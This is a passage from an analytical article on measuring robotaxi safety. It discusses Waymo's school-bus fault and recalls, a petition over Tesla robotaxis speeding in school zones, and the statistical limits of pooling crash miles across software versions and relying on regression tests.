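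A software fault is present in every car running that version, whereas one driver's bad habit around school buses affects only one car. The same situation can therefore produce the same mistake in several cities on the same morning. The company can also correct the fault in every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. An injury rate provides little information about the fault or its correction, because it changes only after somebody is hurt.

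Waymo's injury comparison covers only surface streets, so it would not include a worker hit in a closed freeway lane. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered such lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

There is much less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, but even if the videos are accurate, they don't show how often the cars speed. The agency listed no crashes or injuries among an estimated 1,000 vehicles and has yet to decide whether to grant the petition.

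If the allegation is true, injury counts would be slow to reveal it. A car needs nearly three times the distance to brake from 25 mph as from 15 mph, but this leads to an injury only if a child steps out within the extra distance. Testers could check speeds directly by driving the cars through a few school zones while the lower limit is in force.

### Pooling miles across software versions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software and more than one generation of hardware. Each new version is, strictly speaking, a new system with its own failure rate, as with the retrained Rochester car. Versions can change quickly. The release that caused the school-bus fault reached most cars in mid-September 2025, and its replacement began rolling out on 5 November.

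Waymo defends pooling crash data from different versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting the record into short periods would leave too few crashes in each to measure a rate, and that researchers who study automatic braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. The fleet has also grown, so recent versions account for most of the miles.

It is becoming feasible to estimate pedestrian injury rates separately for each software version. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, a version used for two months covers about 33 million miles. Human drivers would have around 11 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance. If the version had none, its rate would be at most about a quarter of the human one, with 95% confidence. Human drivers would average less than 0.1 pedestrian deaths over the same distance, so a single version's record is practically worthless for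 estimating its death rate, and any claim about deaths will have to rely on miles driven by earlier versions.

Developers can argue that regression tests make the miles driven by earlier versions relevant to a new one. In a regression test, engineers run the new version through situations that earlier versions handled well and check that it does no worse. If the new version is at least as safe in every situation, the old injury rate is a cautious estimate of the new one. Waymo takes a similar position, evaluating each new version against set criteria before release and treating the crash record as a later check on that process.

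The tests need a very large number of situations. Suppose a new version passes 10,000 recorded pedestrian conflicts without a new collision. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. If cars meet one of these conflicts every 10,000 miles, that could mean an additional collision every 33 million miles. Waymo's cars have one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles, so a version that passed every test might still double the rate. The tests must also include the right situations. The August 2025 release presumably passed Waymo's checks, but a change to prediction made an old rule misfire at school buses.

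When the record is treated as evidence about the release process, each release counts as one trial, however many miles the cars drive with it. If a company had put 30 versions on the road and none had raised the injury rate, up to about one release in ten could still be harmful.
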